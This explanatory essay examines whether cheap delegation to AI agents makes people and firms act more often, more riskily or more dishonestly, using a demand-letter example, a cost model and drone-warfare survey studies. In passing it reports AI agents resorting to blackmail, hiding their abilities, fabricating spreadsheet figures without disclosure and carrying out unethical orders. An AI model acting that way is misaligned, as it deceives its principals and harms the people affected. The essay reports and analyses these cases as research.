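# Does Cheaper Delegation to AI Make People and Firms Take More Risks?

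## What would it mean for cheap delegation to make people take more risks?

Delegation means giving an agent a task and some choice over how to do it. People have always delegated to employees, lawyers and soldiers, who cost money and sometimes refuse. Software that acts on instructions costs far less, and it has revived an old worry that people who can act through someone or something else, with little effort, danger, guilt or blame, may attempt things they otherwise would not. Scholars of war raised this worry about armed drones in the early 2010s, and lawyers, economists and psychologists now raise versions of it about artificial intelligence (AI).

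A small firm that owns the rights to a library of photographs might have a paralegal who looks for websites using the pictures without a licence, checks each match, and writes about 50 letters a year threatening legal action. With an AI system that searches, drafts and sends, the same firm could send 50,000. *Automating Extortion*, a student post by Davis for a law journal, describes how such a system might work. One program scans the web for anything that vaguely resembles the protected material, another weighs the legal arguments and writes a letter to suit the recipient, and a third negotiates over the replies while the owner sleeps. This system is hypothetical, but in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan gathers evidence that AI has cut the cost of fifty kinds of message and filing to almost nothing, and legal demand letters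 are among them. In Legal Futures' *Growth in AI-generated legal correspondence "not about to level off"* (2026), in-house lawyers predict that the growth will continue.

### Principals and agents

Economists call the firm the *principal*, meaning the person, firm or state on whose behalf someone acts. The *agent* is whoever or whatever carries out the action, so the paralegal and the AI system are both agents. The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the standard definition of the relationship in 1976, with managers and shareholders in mind, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends it to machines. Under this definition, the principal hands over some authority to decide. A system that picks whom to accuse is therefore an agent, but a franking machine that stamps 50,000 envelopes is not, because it decides nothing. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev,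 Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation assigns responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who answers for the outcome.

By late 2026, people and firms delegate quite a lot to AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) describes law firms that pass due diligence to a system called Harvey and software teams that assign bug fixes to a coding agent called Devin. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) list what an agent could do for someone seeking a government service: read the rules, work out whether the user is entitled to anything, fill in forms, navigate the website, attach documents, track deadlines and make follow-up calls. Actual use looks more modest. They collected 84 recent surges in demand for government services that officials or credible outside sources attributed to AI, and in almost all of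 them a language model wrote the text and a person did the rest by hand. Demand can therefore surge even when AI only writes the text.

### Moral hazard, risk compensation and the volume effect

The worry is usually called *moral hazard*, but the term fits only part of it. *On the Genealogy of Moral Hazard* (Baker, 1996) traces the term to nineteenth-century fire insurers, who used it for a mixture of bad character and temptation and refused to cover people they regarded as moral hazards. Economists later dropped the reference to character and used the term for the tendency of insurance against a loss to weaken the incentive to prevent that loss, which can affect people of good character too. *Moral Dimensions of Moral Hazards* (Braynen, 2013) describes a broader version that doesn't require insurance, in which people expose themselves to more risk when any losses would fall on someone else.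 The essential condition is that people take more risk *because* someone else bears part of the loss.

Baker also argues that conventional economic accounts exaggerate how much real insurance changes what people do. His warning applies well beyond insurance, because an incentive to be careless does not necessarily make people careless. Researchers have to measure how much it changes behavior.

*Risk compensation* looks similar, but it means that people take less care because they are better protected, even when the remaining loss is their own. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) describes the best-known case, the Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman for his work on car safety regulation. Better belts, brakes and steering make drivers more confident, so they drive more dangerously. A belted driver who crashes still suffers the injuries. People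 often confuse this with moral hazard. The journalist Paul Solman, answering a reader's question for PBS, gave fast driving with a seat belt as an example of moral hazard. The distinction is not clear-cut, since the fast driver also endangers pedestrians. An example of risk compensation with AI would be a firm that lets an agent check its contracts for traps and then signs contracts it would once have avoided. If the agent missed a trap, the firm would bear the loss.

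The *volume effect* occurs when an act takes less effort or money and people do more of it, while who bears any harm stays the same. It requires neither protection nor a victim. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) contains a simple version for lawsuits, in which a person with a legal problem can hire a lawyer, proceed without one or drop the matter, and AI lowers only the cost of drafting. As an invented example, suppose a claim is worth $1,000 and the claimant has a one-in-five chance of winning without a lawyer, so the expected gain is $200. If drafting takes time worth $400 to the claimant, it makes sense to drop the claim. If AI reduces that to $100, it makes sense to file. The chance of winning and each person's share of any harm haven't changed. Older technology has had the same effect. Schmitz and colleagues cite a study of Boston, where reports rose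 by 33% after the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services.

Totals alone will not separate the volume effect from moral hazard, because either can produce the same increase. In the textbook case of moral hazard, patients use more health care because other policyholders pay for it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *The Three Moral Hazards of Health Insurance* begins with this case. If patients instead go to the doctor more often because a clinic has opened across the road, the increase is a volume effect.

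The volume effect is certainly at work in the photograph firm, but the role of moral hazard is less obvious. A shop owner who receives a mistaken demand has to hire a lawyer or pay up, and the firm bears little of that harm. It bore just as little when the paralegal wrote the letters, but the paralegal's salary limited how many it sent. Cheap delegation can therefore remove a limit on the effects of an existing moral hazard without increasing the hazard itself. The hazard would increase only if the firm's own share of the harm also shrank, for instance because courts or customers blamed the software. Making the firm pay for its mistaken letters would therefore address the moral hazard, but it wouldn't reduce the large volume of well-founded letters.

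### From insurance to drones to software

The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who wrote *Drone Warfare* (2014), applied moral hazard to war. According to Walsh and Schulzke, they argued that a government that sends drones risks none of its own soldiers and little public censure, while people abroad bear the danger, so force becomes more attractive. David Cortright had made a related point in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Wittes and Singh* (2012). He was concerned that having the weapons at hand may weaken moral and political constraints on using force at all, though he did not object to keeping soldiers safe. Walsh and Schulzke later tested the idea in survey experiments on the American public and found no moral hazard, which leaves open how presidents and generals respond.

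Civilian principals stand to lose different things from military ones, since a firm that sends letters has no soldiers at risk. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines *moral cost*, the discomfort of looking dishonest to oneself or others. Principals who must spell out the lie to the machine feel this discomfort, but those who can name a goal and let the machine find the dishonest route may avoid it. A human agent may also refuse a dishonest order, even at a financial loss, while a machine has no such discomfort to overcome. Delegation can thus remove danger, effort or guilt, and there is no reason to assume that people respond to all three in the same way.

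### More acts, riskier acts, more dishonest acts

Suppose the photograph firm buys the AI system. It *acts more often* if it sends more letters of the kind it always sent, each resting on a carefully checked match. It chooses *riskier acts*, meaning acts with a larger expected loss, whoever bears that loss, if it starts accusing people on thinner evidence or threatening large companies that could sue it back. Its acts are *more dishonest* if it demands money for pictures it knows it does not own. Writers often conflate these changes, but any of them can happen without the others. If the firm sends fifty thousand accurate letters instead of fifty, each letter is no riskier than before, and a knowingly false claim of ownership is dishonest however many letters the firm sends.

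Evidence on frequency is the easiest to get. It requires counts from before and after the tool arrived, preferably with a comparison group that did not have it. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of US federal civil suits, excluding prisoner petitions, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. But Cohen-Sasson did not observe who used AI, and treats a rise in filings alone as an ambiguous signal. Schmitz and colleagues likewise warn that their 84 cases do not support causal claims.

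Counting acts does not show how risky each one is, and averages can mislead. Cohen-Sasson also found a dismissal rate of 61.1% among complaints that bore the marks of AI drafting, against 53.6% among comparable complaints that did not. As with the $1,000 claim, cheaper drafting leads people to file cases that were not worth filing before, often because their odds were poor. The average case then gets weaker even if the people who would have filed anyway choose no worse cases than before. The flagged complaints also came more often from first-time filers, who may be less good at filing. To show that principals choose riskier acts, a researcher has to give similar people the same options and change only the agent. Walsh and Schulzke's experiments took this form, asking respondents to judge attacks by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops while varying whether a peaceful alternative existed.

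Measuring dishonesty also requires knowing what the honest answer would have been. Researchers rarely know this outside the laboratory, where a baseless letter may be a lie or a mistake. Köbis and colleagues had participants report die rolls for money, so the only honest report was the number rolled. In their experiments with language models, they recorded what principals asked for separately from what agents then did. Otherwise, they could not have told whether a rise in false reports came from principals asking for more cheating or from agents refusing less of it.

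More action is not necessarily bad. Schmitz and colleagues say that higher demand for public services is not in itself harmful, and they note that some governments tolerate or deliberately maintain paperwork that stops people from claiming. Mohamed and Curran (2026), two lawyers writing about the consumer-facing businesses that receive AI-drafted claims, concede that the tools used to produce demand letters at scale also help people with legitimate claims organise their facts and make their case. The photograph firm may also be justified in sending more letters. If 50,000 websites really do use its pictures without paying, 50 letters a year leave nearly all of them unchallenged.

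Total harm can still grow even if each act is no riskier. If one letter in ten accuses the wrong person through honest error, the firm wrongs five people a year with its paralegal and 5,000 with its AI system. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the other 45,000 letters achieve. Honest senders may also lose something, because effort used to be a sign of seriousness. Narayanan's list includes a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of five million cover letters on a freelancing site. AI use made callbacks more likely, but the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 51%, because employers learned much less from a tailored letter once everyone could produce one.

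### Bold principals and disobedient agents

Economists who write about moral hazard in delegation usually focus on the agent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) gives the standard account: the principal collects the reward but cannot observe the agent's effort, so the agent cuts corners. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* finds a similar problem with AI agents whose price depends on how much computation they use. Researchers disagree about how far AI agents have interests of their own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that they have none. Tomašev and colleagues are more careful, and write that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda but may still exploit loopholes in the goals that designers give them. This more careful view seems better, since *Teaming Up with AI* cites agents that resorted to blackmail or hid their abilities.

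All of that concerns an agent that disobeys. If the photograph firm tells its system to contact only confirmed infringers, and the system widens the list to bring in more money, the system has exceeded its instructions. But if the firm sets the standard for a match so low that it knows innocent people will get letters, the system is following orders and the firm is taking the risk. Whether cheap delegation makes people take more risks is a question about this second case. Making agents more obedient doesn't answer it, and might make things worse, because a reckless principal can go further with an agent that never objects. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) summarises their remedy, which is to build systems that refuse illegal actions even when the principal orders them.

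The boundary is less clear when a principal sets a goal and doesn't check how the agent pursues it. A firm might tell its AI system to maximise income from settlements and never read the letters the system sends. If the system then threatens innocent people, the firm has ordered nothing unlawful and the system has broken no instruction. But if the firm could foresee where the goal would lead, it chose that risk just as much as if it had written the letters itself.

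## How could a cheaper agent change what its principal decides?

Before sending a letter, the owner of the photograph firm has several things to weigh up. The letter may bring in a settlement, but it takes work, it may reach an innocent person who fights back, and the owner may feel bad about sending it. An AI system can change any of these, so it helps to write them down separately. Suppose that the principal acts when

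kB > c + s·p·H + m

B is the gain if the agent carries out the order, and k is the chance that it does. The effort and money that the order takes are c. The order leads to harm of size H with probability p, so the expected harm is p·H. The principal's *cost share*, s, is the fraction of that harm the principal bears, and m is the moral cost. B, c, H and m have to be in the same units so that the terms can be added up, which means treating discomfort as if it had a price, although that is artificial.

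Economists have long used rules of this kind. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but different benefits and costs. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* models lawsuits with a simpler rule that leaves out harm and moral cost. In its model, when drafting becomes cheaper, some people who would have dropped the matter file their own suits, and so do some who would have hired a lawyer. Only the first group adds to the total number of lawsuits, so the increase in self-filed suits overstates the increase in the total.

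Hardly anyone does this calculation before acting. Schmitz and colleagues accept that stigma and other frictions shape what individuals do, but note that such models often describe a whole population well. The rule also depends on what the principal believes, so a principal who wrongly thinks an agent is safe will act on too low a value of p.

### What delegation does to each term

The fall in c is the easiest change to document. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), people charged $24.79 per task on average, while AI agents cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. Schmitz and colleagues note that an agent can also take over the emotional strain of repeated contact with officials. This strain belongs in c rather than m because it has nothing to do with guilt.

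Agents are not always cheap, though. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, puts the cost of each solved task at between $19 and $838, depending on the model. For every model, at least 83% of the budget went to tasks it never solved, and a principal pays for those failures too. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50 on average.

Failure also lowers k, so k depends on competence as well as obedience. A human agent who breaks the law for a principal may face a fine, the loss of a licence or prosecution, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that such penalties are very difficult to apply to software. The penalties give a person a reason to refuse that a machine lacks. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which machines carried out fully unethical instructions much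 more often than people did. Designers can lower k again for illegal orders by building systems that refuse them.

An agent may also accept a job and do it badly. The agents in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* had success rates 32.5% to 49.5% below those of people, although the models behind them are now out of date. An agent that refuses a job prevents both the gain and the harm, so p falls along with k, but one that bungles the job may lose the gain and still do the harm. One agent in the study could not read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so.

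Delegation can raise or lower the share of the cost that the user bears. The share falls if nobody can trace an anonymous agent back to its user, a problem that *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes to solve by tying agents to identifiable people. It also falls if the vendor promises to cover the user's losses, and *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that some contracts for generative AI already contain such promises. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that English negligence law could also lower the share, because a user is liable only for foreseeable harm and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. But the same paper expects negligence claims to matter more as the dangers of agents become common knowledge, which would raise the user's share.

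Principals may find it morally easier to be dishonest when they can name a goal and leave the dishonest details to a machine. However, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome when the human's teammate was an AI than when it was another person. Principals who care what others think may therefore feel more exposed to blame with a machine, which could make dishonesty harder.

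Using an agent can also raise or lower the benefit, B. Schmitz and colleagues expect agents to gather everything relevant to an application, so that the applicant receives the maximum benefit. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) models a case where B falls because weaker candidates can use AI to imitate stronger ones. In that model, the stronger candidates have to produce better work to stand out, so they gain less from work of the old standard.

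The volume effect comes from a fall in c, moral hazard works through s, and risk compensation begins with a fall in p or H.

### A worked example

Suppose an act brings the principal a gain of 100 and the agent is certain to carry out the order, so k is 1. The effort costs 60. The expected harm is 100, half of which falls on the principal, and the moral cost is 20. The principal's costs come to 60 + 50 + 20 = 130, so the principal refrains. An AI agent cuts the cost of effort to 10. The total drops to 80, so the principal goes ahead and comes out 20 better off.

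Society gains 100, spends 10 on effort and suffers the full 100 in harm, so it loses 10. Including the principal's own discomfort would raise the loss to 30. The cost share stayed at one half throughout.

The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The useful act has the same gain of 100, cost share and moral cost, but its expected harm is only 20 and its old effort cost is 85.

| Case | Effort | Principal's part of the harm | Moral cost | Principal's total | Does the principal act? | Result for society if the act goes ahead |
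|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful act, costly agent | 60 | 50 | 20 | 130 | No | −60 |
| Harmful act, cheap agent | 10 | 50 | 20 | 80 | Yes | −10 |
| Harmful act, cheap agent, principal bears all the harm | 10 | 100 | 20 | 130 | No | −10 |
| Useful act, costly agent | 85 | 10 | 20 | 115 | No | −5 |
| Useful act, cheap agent | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | Yes | +70 |

The same saving therefore leads the principal to take both the harmful act and the useful one. With these invented numbers, one useful act makes up for seven harmful ones, so whether cheap delegation is good or bad overall depends on how many acts of each kind become worthwhile to the principal when the price falls. Making the principal bear all of the harm stops the harmful act but not the useful one, whose costs would rise only from 40 to 50. Any cost share of 0.7 or more is enough to stop the harmful act.

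A fall in the cost share can lead the principal to go ahead with the harmful act even if effort stays the same. If effort still costs 60 and the cost share drops from 0.5 to 0.1, the principal's costs come to 90, which is less than the gain of 100. Society then loses the 60 spent on effort, because the harm cancels out the gain. Removing the moral cost alone would leave costs of 110, so the principal would still refrain. An agent's reluctance can replace some of the restraint that effort used to provide. A cheap agent that refuses half the time would halve the expected gain and the expected harm to 50 each. The principal would then face costs of 10 + 25 + 20 = 55, more than the expected gain, and would refrain.

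Cheaper effort can make an act attractive to the principal while it is still bad for society, because the principal ignores some of the harm. In the harmful case the ignored harm is 50, and the moral cost of 20 makes up for only part of it. The principal will act if the gain left after paying for effort is above 70, but society benefits only if it is above 100. The lower price raises this remaining gain from 40, which is too low for either, to 90, which is enough for the principal but not for society. If the act had brought in 115 instead of 100, the same saving would have raised the remaining gain from 55 to 105, making the act worth doing for society too.

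It matters here that the 100 is new wealth and not, as in a theft, wealth taken from someone else. Becker measures the net damage from offences as the harm to others minus the gain to offenders. If the photograph firm's 100 is money that an innocent shop owner pays to be left alone, the harm has to include the shop owner's loss of 100.

### More acts or worse acts

Total harm is the number of acts multiplied by the average harm of each. The paralegal sent 50 letters with an error rate of one in ten, which wronged five people. The photograph firm's 50,000 letters would wrong five people only if the error rate fell to one in ten thousand. An AI system could therefore make errors far less often than the paralegal and still wrong more people.

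Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, similarly distinguishes how much care people take from how often they do an activity. If x is the money spent on care each time, p(x) the chance of an accident and h the harm, then doing something z times costs society z·(x + p(x)·h). A negligence rule makes people pay only when they have been careless. Those who take proper care pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they do the activity too often. A firm could check every letter to the standard a court expects and still send too many.

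The decision rule predicts more acts when c falls and nothing else changes, but not whether the average act will be more harmful. For a given gain, a cheaper agent lets in acts with a higher expected harm, because less of the gain has to cover the cost of the effort. It also lets in small acts that previously weren't worth the effort. A claim worth 30, with an expected harm of 4, isn't worth making when the effort costs 60, but may be when it costs 10. If most of the new acts are like this, the average harm goes down.

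Cheap agents can also lower the price of precautions. Suppose that a check would reduce the expected harm in the worked example from 100 to 40. Society would save 60, but a principal with a cost share of one half would save only 30. If a person does the check for 40, the principal won't buy it. If an AI system does the same check for 5, the principal buys it, the act goes ahead, and society gains 100 − 10 − 5 − 40 = 45 instead of losing 10. A principal with a cost share of zero would save nothing from the check, so it wouldn't buy it at any price unless it had a reason of conscience or reputation to do so.

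*How to Count AIs* argues that holding a principal accountable doesn't deter harm that would have been impracticable to prevent. This seems right about how much care the principal takes, since nobody can take a precaution that doesn't exist, but wrong about how often the principal acts. In the worked example, the principal has no precaution available, yet having to bear the full harm still changes the decision because the principal can choose not to act.

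People who receive AI-assisted work can also use AI to check it. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) models academic journals, where AI makes papers easier to write and takes over some of the routine checks. Reviewing gets slower if submissions grow faster than the journals' capacity to handle them. Mediocre papers with no detectable errors are the worst problem, because automatic checks can't remove them, so a human has to read them. The model doesn't show whether submissions or capacity will grow faster.

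Limiting the number of acts may not help much, since people can put more into each one. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models the burden on a reviewing body as the number of submissions times the load each imposes. Under a limit, applicants can improve their chances only by changing what each submission contains. The time needed for writing used to keep submissions short, but AI weakens that restraint. The effect should come fastest in work that requires almost no physical activity, such as drafting patents or legal briefs. Similarly, a firm allowed to send only 50 demand letters a year might make each one longer and more frightening.

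Records could reduce both the number of acts and the harm each one does. Software can keep every instruction and step, unlike a conversation in a corridor. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes using observable agent behavior to estimate the losses an insurer would have to cover. If premiums rose with the estimated risk, reckless principals would pay more before anything went wrong. The records would also make it harder for a principal to deny having asked for something, provided that someone keeps them and a victim can obtain them.

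### How far the comparison with war holds

In *Drones, counterfactuals, and equilibria*, the philosopher Ord (2014) treats the argument about drones as one about prices. Before a country has drones, its willingness to fight and the number of wars it enters are in balance. Drones upset that balance by making war cheaper, and the country enters more wars until it reaches a new balance. Ord thinks this argument has considerable force and applies to much more than drones. Better battlefield medicine also makes war less deadly for a country's soldiers, and hardly anyone objects to it. Conscription has the opposite effect, because it puts the children of voters and politicians at risk.

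Ord's reservations closely match the worked example. Each war may do less harm, so total harm could fall even as the number of wars rises. Some of the extra wars may be worth fighting, such as an intervention to stop a genocide. The advantage may also be temporary, because other countries will get drones too. Ord also says it matters what the drones replace. They may spare civilians if they replace bombers and endanger them if they replace soldiers on the ground, though he cites early figures from Pakistan that suggest replacing soldiers may spare civilians too. For the photograph firm, it likewise matters whether the AI system replaces a careful paralegal or a careless one.

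Ord suggests that economists could estimate how strongly the number of wars responds to their cost. He puts the typical response to a 10% fall in cost at an increase of between zero and 10%. If the increase is 5%, the country's own losses fall by about 5.5%, because it fights 5% more wars that each cost it 10% less. If each war is as deadly as before for people on the other side, their losses rise by 5%. Whoever controls the cheap agent can benefit while everyone else does worse, and the same could happen with a firm and the people it writes to.

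Di Nucci, in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, questions the assumption that drones are tempting because they save soldiers. He cites a 2013 speech in which President Obama defended drone operations by warning that ground troops would make the United States look like an occupying army. Drone strikes are also harder for journalists to cover and, he writes, escape some of the procedures that govern other operations. A country might therefore fight more readily even if its own losses rose, for instance because terrorists attacked its civilians in return. Di Nucci offers no evidence that this has happened, but he shows that the claim that fewer casualties lead to more wars needs its own argument. Similarly, if firms act more boldly through AI, they may do so for reasons other than the money saved.

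Distance carries over easily to civilian life, since the photograph firm's owner never has to speak to the shop owner whom the software accuses. Reduced exposure carries over too, although an AI system spares the owner a dull job and a paralegal who might object or talk to a journalist, rather than the physical danger that a drone spares a pilot. Deniability carries over in part. A firm that only told its system to maximise settlements can plead that it never asked for threats, much as a government can hide behind secrecy. But governments can usually keep their records secret more easily than a firm, which may have to hand its own over in a lawsuit.

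The biggest difference is access to courts. A family abroad can seldom sue the government that sent a drone, while a shop owner who is falsely accused can at least try to sue the firm. Shavell argues that one advantage of liability is that it draws on what victims know about how they were harmed. Liability only works if the victim can find the wrongdoer and the wrongdoer can pay.

Customers can also make a firm careful without a lawsuit. Shavell explains that if buyers know exactly how risky a product is, they pay less for a risky one, so the firm bears the cost of the danger through lower prices. This doesn't protect the shop owner, who never bought anything from the photograph firm. It also works poorly when buyers can't judge the risk, which is probably common with AI systems.

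Competitors have a more mixed effect. A military rival that acquires drones can strike back, which increases the losses from fighting. A business rival that acquires the same software mostly reduces the gain from each letter, because people who receive ten automated demands a week may start to ignore them. But a firm that needs the income could respond by sending more letters or harsher ones.

Finally, civilian principals often risk their own money. Unlike a political leader who orders a strike, a trader whose software makes a bad bet may personally lose everything that went into it. The trader's cost share is then close to one, and little moral hazard remains. Confidence in the machine can still make people careless. In *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*, which they describe as speculative, the NASA engineers Morris, Maddalon and Miner separate this problem from the case of owners who deploy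 an autonomous system without accepting responsibility for its failures. They think liability can often deal with such owners. But people who take risks around a machine because they trust it too much already stand to suffer the harm themselves, so for them the engineers look to the machine's design instead.

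## Do people favour the use of force more when drones carry it out?

Kaag and Kreps argue that drones make force more attractive by moving the danger from a government's own soldiers to people abroad. In a passage that Walsh and Schulzke quote, Kaag and Kreps add that even a successful strike used to carry a risk of retribution, and that drones have reduced this risk too for some governments. They expect killing to become even cheaper as drones grow more autonomous and private firms operate them.

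Kaag and Kreps also argue that drones weaken democratic accountability. When voters fear for soldiers, a government has to justify a war before starting it, and Kaag and Kreps see this pressure as one of the main ways citizens hold leaders to account. Once no soldiers are at risk, voters have less reason to object, so leaders have less need to justify a war to them. A review of their book, *drone warfare*, describes the moral worry as expediency coming to overshadow the question of whether a strike is right. The political theorist Walzer (2016), in *Just & Unjust Targeted Killing & Drone Warfare*, adds that because drone strikes are easy, governments are tempted to relax the rules for strikes as well as to carry out more of them. If he is right, drones would lead to riskier strikes as well as more of them, and the added risk would fall on foreigners.

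Lower losses could also make war more likely between states that would both prefer to settle. Walsh and Schulzke describe the usual model, in which each side compares a settlement with what it expects from fighting. In an invented example, two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger one has a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 20. The stronger state expects 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it will accept any settlement worth at least 40. The weaker one expects 40 − 20 = 20, so it will give up as much as 80. Any settlement that gives the stronger state between 40 and 80 is therefore better for both than war. If drones cut the stronger state's losses to 5, it will hold out for at least 55. A settlement is still possible, but the acceptable range shrinks from 40 to 25.

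All of this assumes that the prospect of losing soldiers makes people less willing to use force, and political scientists disagree about how much it does. Walsh and Schulzke trace the idea to John Mueller, who found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, most sharply after the first losses. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler later argued that Americans will tolerate quite heavy losses in a war they expect to win. If they are right, sparing soldiers matters less than Kaag and Kreps suppose.

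Opinion polls can't show whether people favour force more because drones carry it out. *U.S. Public Support for Drone Strikes* (2016), a report by the American think tank Center for a New American Security, cites a Gallup poll from February 2013 in which 65% of the public backed the government's drone strikes. But nobody knows how many of the same people would have backed the same attacks by ground troops. Wars that a government decided not to fight are even harder to study, because they leave no casualty figures to compare with the polls. Researchers have therefore presented people with invented crises, changed only the weapon, and compared the answers.

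### What officers would launch

*Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg, 2019) presented a hypothetical crisis to 78 military officers at two US Air Force colleges. A rival state has started to develop chemical weapons and has previously threatened its neighbours with them. The United States plans to destroy the chemical weapons factory. Some officers read that it would send special operations troops, others a bomber with a crew, and the rest a remotely piloted aircraft. All read that success was moderately likely and that there was a 50% chance of the enemy attacking the force. They then said whether they would advise their director of operations to launch the mission.

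In the ground-troops group, 2 of the 25 officers would launch (8%), compared with 8 of 26 in the bomber group (31%) and 17 of 27 in the drone group (63%). Because the groups are small, the true gap between ground troops and drones could be roughly 35 to 75 percentage points, but even the low end would be a large difference.

The officers' written reasons fit Kaag and Kreps's account. A third of the drone group mentioned the low risk to American forces, while nobody in the other groups did. In the ground-troops group, 60% called the mission too risky or too unlikely to succeed, compared with 18.5% in the drone group, even though both groups had read the same odds. But more than a third of the drone group refused to launch. Some doubted that a drone could destroy the factory, and others feared that a failed strike would provoke the rival into using the weapons.

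The gap probably overstates how much extra force drones would produce. Some officers who turned down the bomber or the ground troops suggested sending a drone instead, and one Air Force major also proposed a cruise missile. These officers wanted a safer way to attack and might have approved the strike if there were none, so the 8% doesn't estimate how often officers would strike in a world without drones.

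Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which 28 people, nearly all with military experience, split into seven teams and planned a reconnaissance flight near a hostile border. Each team could send a crewed plane, an unarmed drone with similar sensors, or both. Six teams sent only the drone and the seventh sent both. Every team thought the drone put fewer Americans at risk, and one also liked that the United States could more easily deny having sent it. The exercise shows why planners prefer drones, but not whether drones lead to extra missions, because every team had to send an aircraft.

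### What the public approves

When Lin-Greenberg gave the chemical weapons case to 303 American adults from an online panel, the type of force made no significant difference to support for an attack. Launching was favoured by 61% of those asked about ground troops, 57% of those asked about the drone and 52% of those asked about the bomber. The most common reason given in every group was that the attack would provide security. Only a fifth of the members of the public asked about ground troops thought the mission too risky or unlikely to succeed, compared with three fifths of the officers. Lin-Greenberg suggests that members of the public may not know enough about military operations to judge the risks, and that it is unrealistic to ask them whether to launch an attack.

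A separate survey of 1,609 adults used the same mission but measured approval of the government's plan. It also varied whether success was likely or unlikely. This time, the choice of weapon had a large effect on approval.

| Who answered, and what they favoured | Ground troops | Crewed bomber | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers, launching | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 members of the public, launching | 61% | 52% | 57% |
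| 1,609 members of the public, plan unlikely to succeed | 15.6% | 20.3% | 40.1% |
| 1,609 members of the public, plan likely to succeed | 53% | 61.3% | 77.1% |

The two public surveys differ by more than chance can easily explain. Support for using force was about 24 points higher with drones than with ground troops in the larger survey, but at most about 10 points higher in the smaller one, even allowing for the margin of error. People may find it easier to approve a government's plan than to order an attack themselves, and so respond more to details such as the weapon. But this can't fully explain the difference, because the officers also had to say whether to launch, and they responded very strongly to the weapon. The officers may have thought harder about who would get hurt.

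The chance of success affected approval more than the choice of weapon did. Using drones instead of ground troops raised approval by 24 points, whether success was likely or not. Raising the odds of success from low to high increased approval by 37 points for both drones and ground troops. More people approved of sending ground troops on a mission likely to succeed (53%) than of sending drones on one likely to fail (40.1%). Lin-Greenberg writes that the odds "dwarfed" the weapon, which seems too strong, since their effect was only about one and a half times as large. The comparison also depends on how far apart people imagined "low" and "high" odds to be, since the survey gave no numbers. Still, the result supports Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler's view that Americans care more about winning than about avoiding casualties.

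Drones didn't turn minority support into majority support in either case. Most people rejected the ground attack that would probably fail, and support stayed below half when drones would carry out the attack. Most people already supported the ground attack that would probably succeed. Drones might create a majority for a mission with a chance of success between those two.

These figures also suggest that drones could lead people to choose riskier operations, not only more of them. Suppose a government proposes equal numbers of promising and unpromising operations, and carries out each kind in proportion to its approval. Unpromising operations would make up 23% of those carried out with ground troops (15.6 out of 68.6) and 34% of those carried out with drones (40.1 out of 117.2). The average operation would therefore be less likely to succeed, even though drones raised approval by about the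 same number of points for both kinds. Cheaper drafting can weaken the average lawsuit in the same way.

People's explanations again point to the safety of soldiers. When success was likely, 34.3% of those who read about drones mentioned the low risk to American forces, compared with 1.5% of those who read about ground troops. People who wanted the United States to take an active part in foreign conflicts supported drones and ground troops about equally. This suggests drones mainly increase support among people who are otherwise reluctant to intervene.

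### Sending, shooting down and hitting back

In a 2016 survey, published as *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (2017), CNAS asked about both the first move in a military operation and what might follow. The scenario was a territorial dispute involving the respondent's country or a close ally. Half of the respondents read about drones throughout, and the other half read about crewed aircraft. They said whether they would approve of sending the aircraft into the disputed territory with a 50% chance of losing them, shooting down the other side's aircraft there, and retaliating after a loss by shooting down the next enemy plane, whether or not it had a crew.

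Among 259 Americans from an online panel, more approved of sending drones (about 52%) than crewed aircraft (42%). More also approved of shooting down the other side's drones (72%) than its crewed aircraft (45%). But fewer would retaliate for the loss of a drone (23%) than for the loss of a crewed aircraft (64%). Lin-Greenberg's wargames also support this difference in retaliation.

The 10-point gap for sending aircraft is the least certain of the three. CNAS reports it as statistically significant, but with about 130 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error is about 12 points. The other two gaps are far larger than the margin of error.

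CNAS also surveyed 656 people with an interest in defence, recruited by email, on the web and through social media. Nearly half had served in the armed forces, and nearly half had worked with drones. They too were more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft, though by a smaller margin than the general public. Their answers on retaliation were very close to the public's. The roughly 100 respondents from outside the United States gave essentially the same answers as the Americans. Professional experience with drones made no difference to whether people wanted to send them, but a favourable view of robots did.

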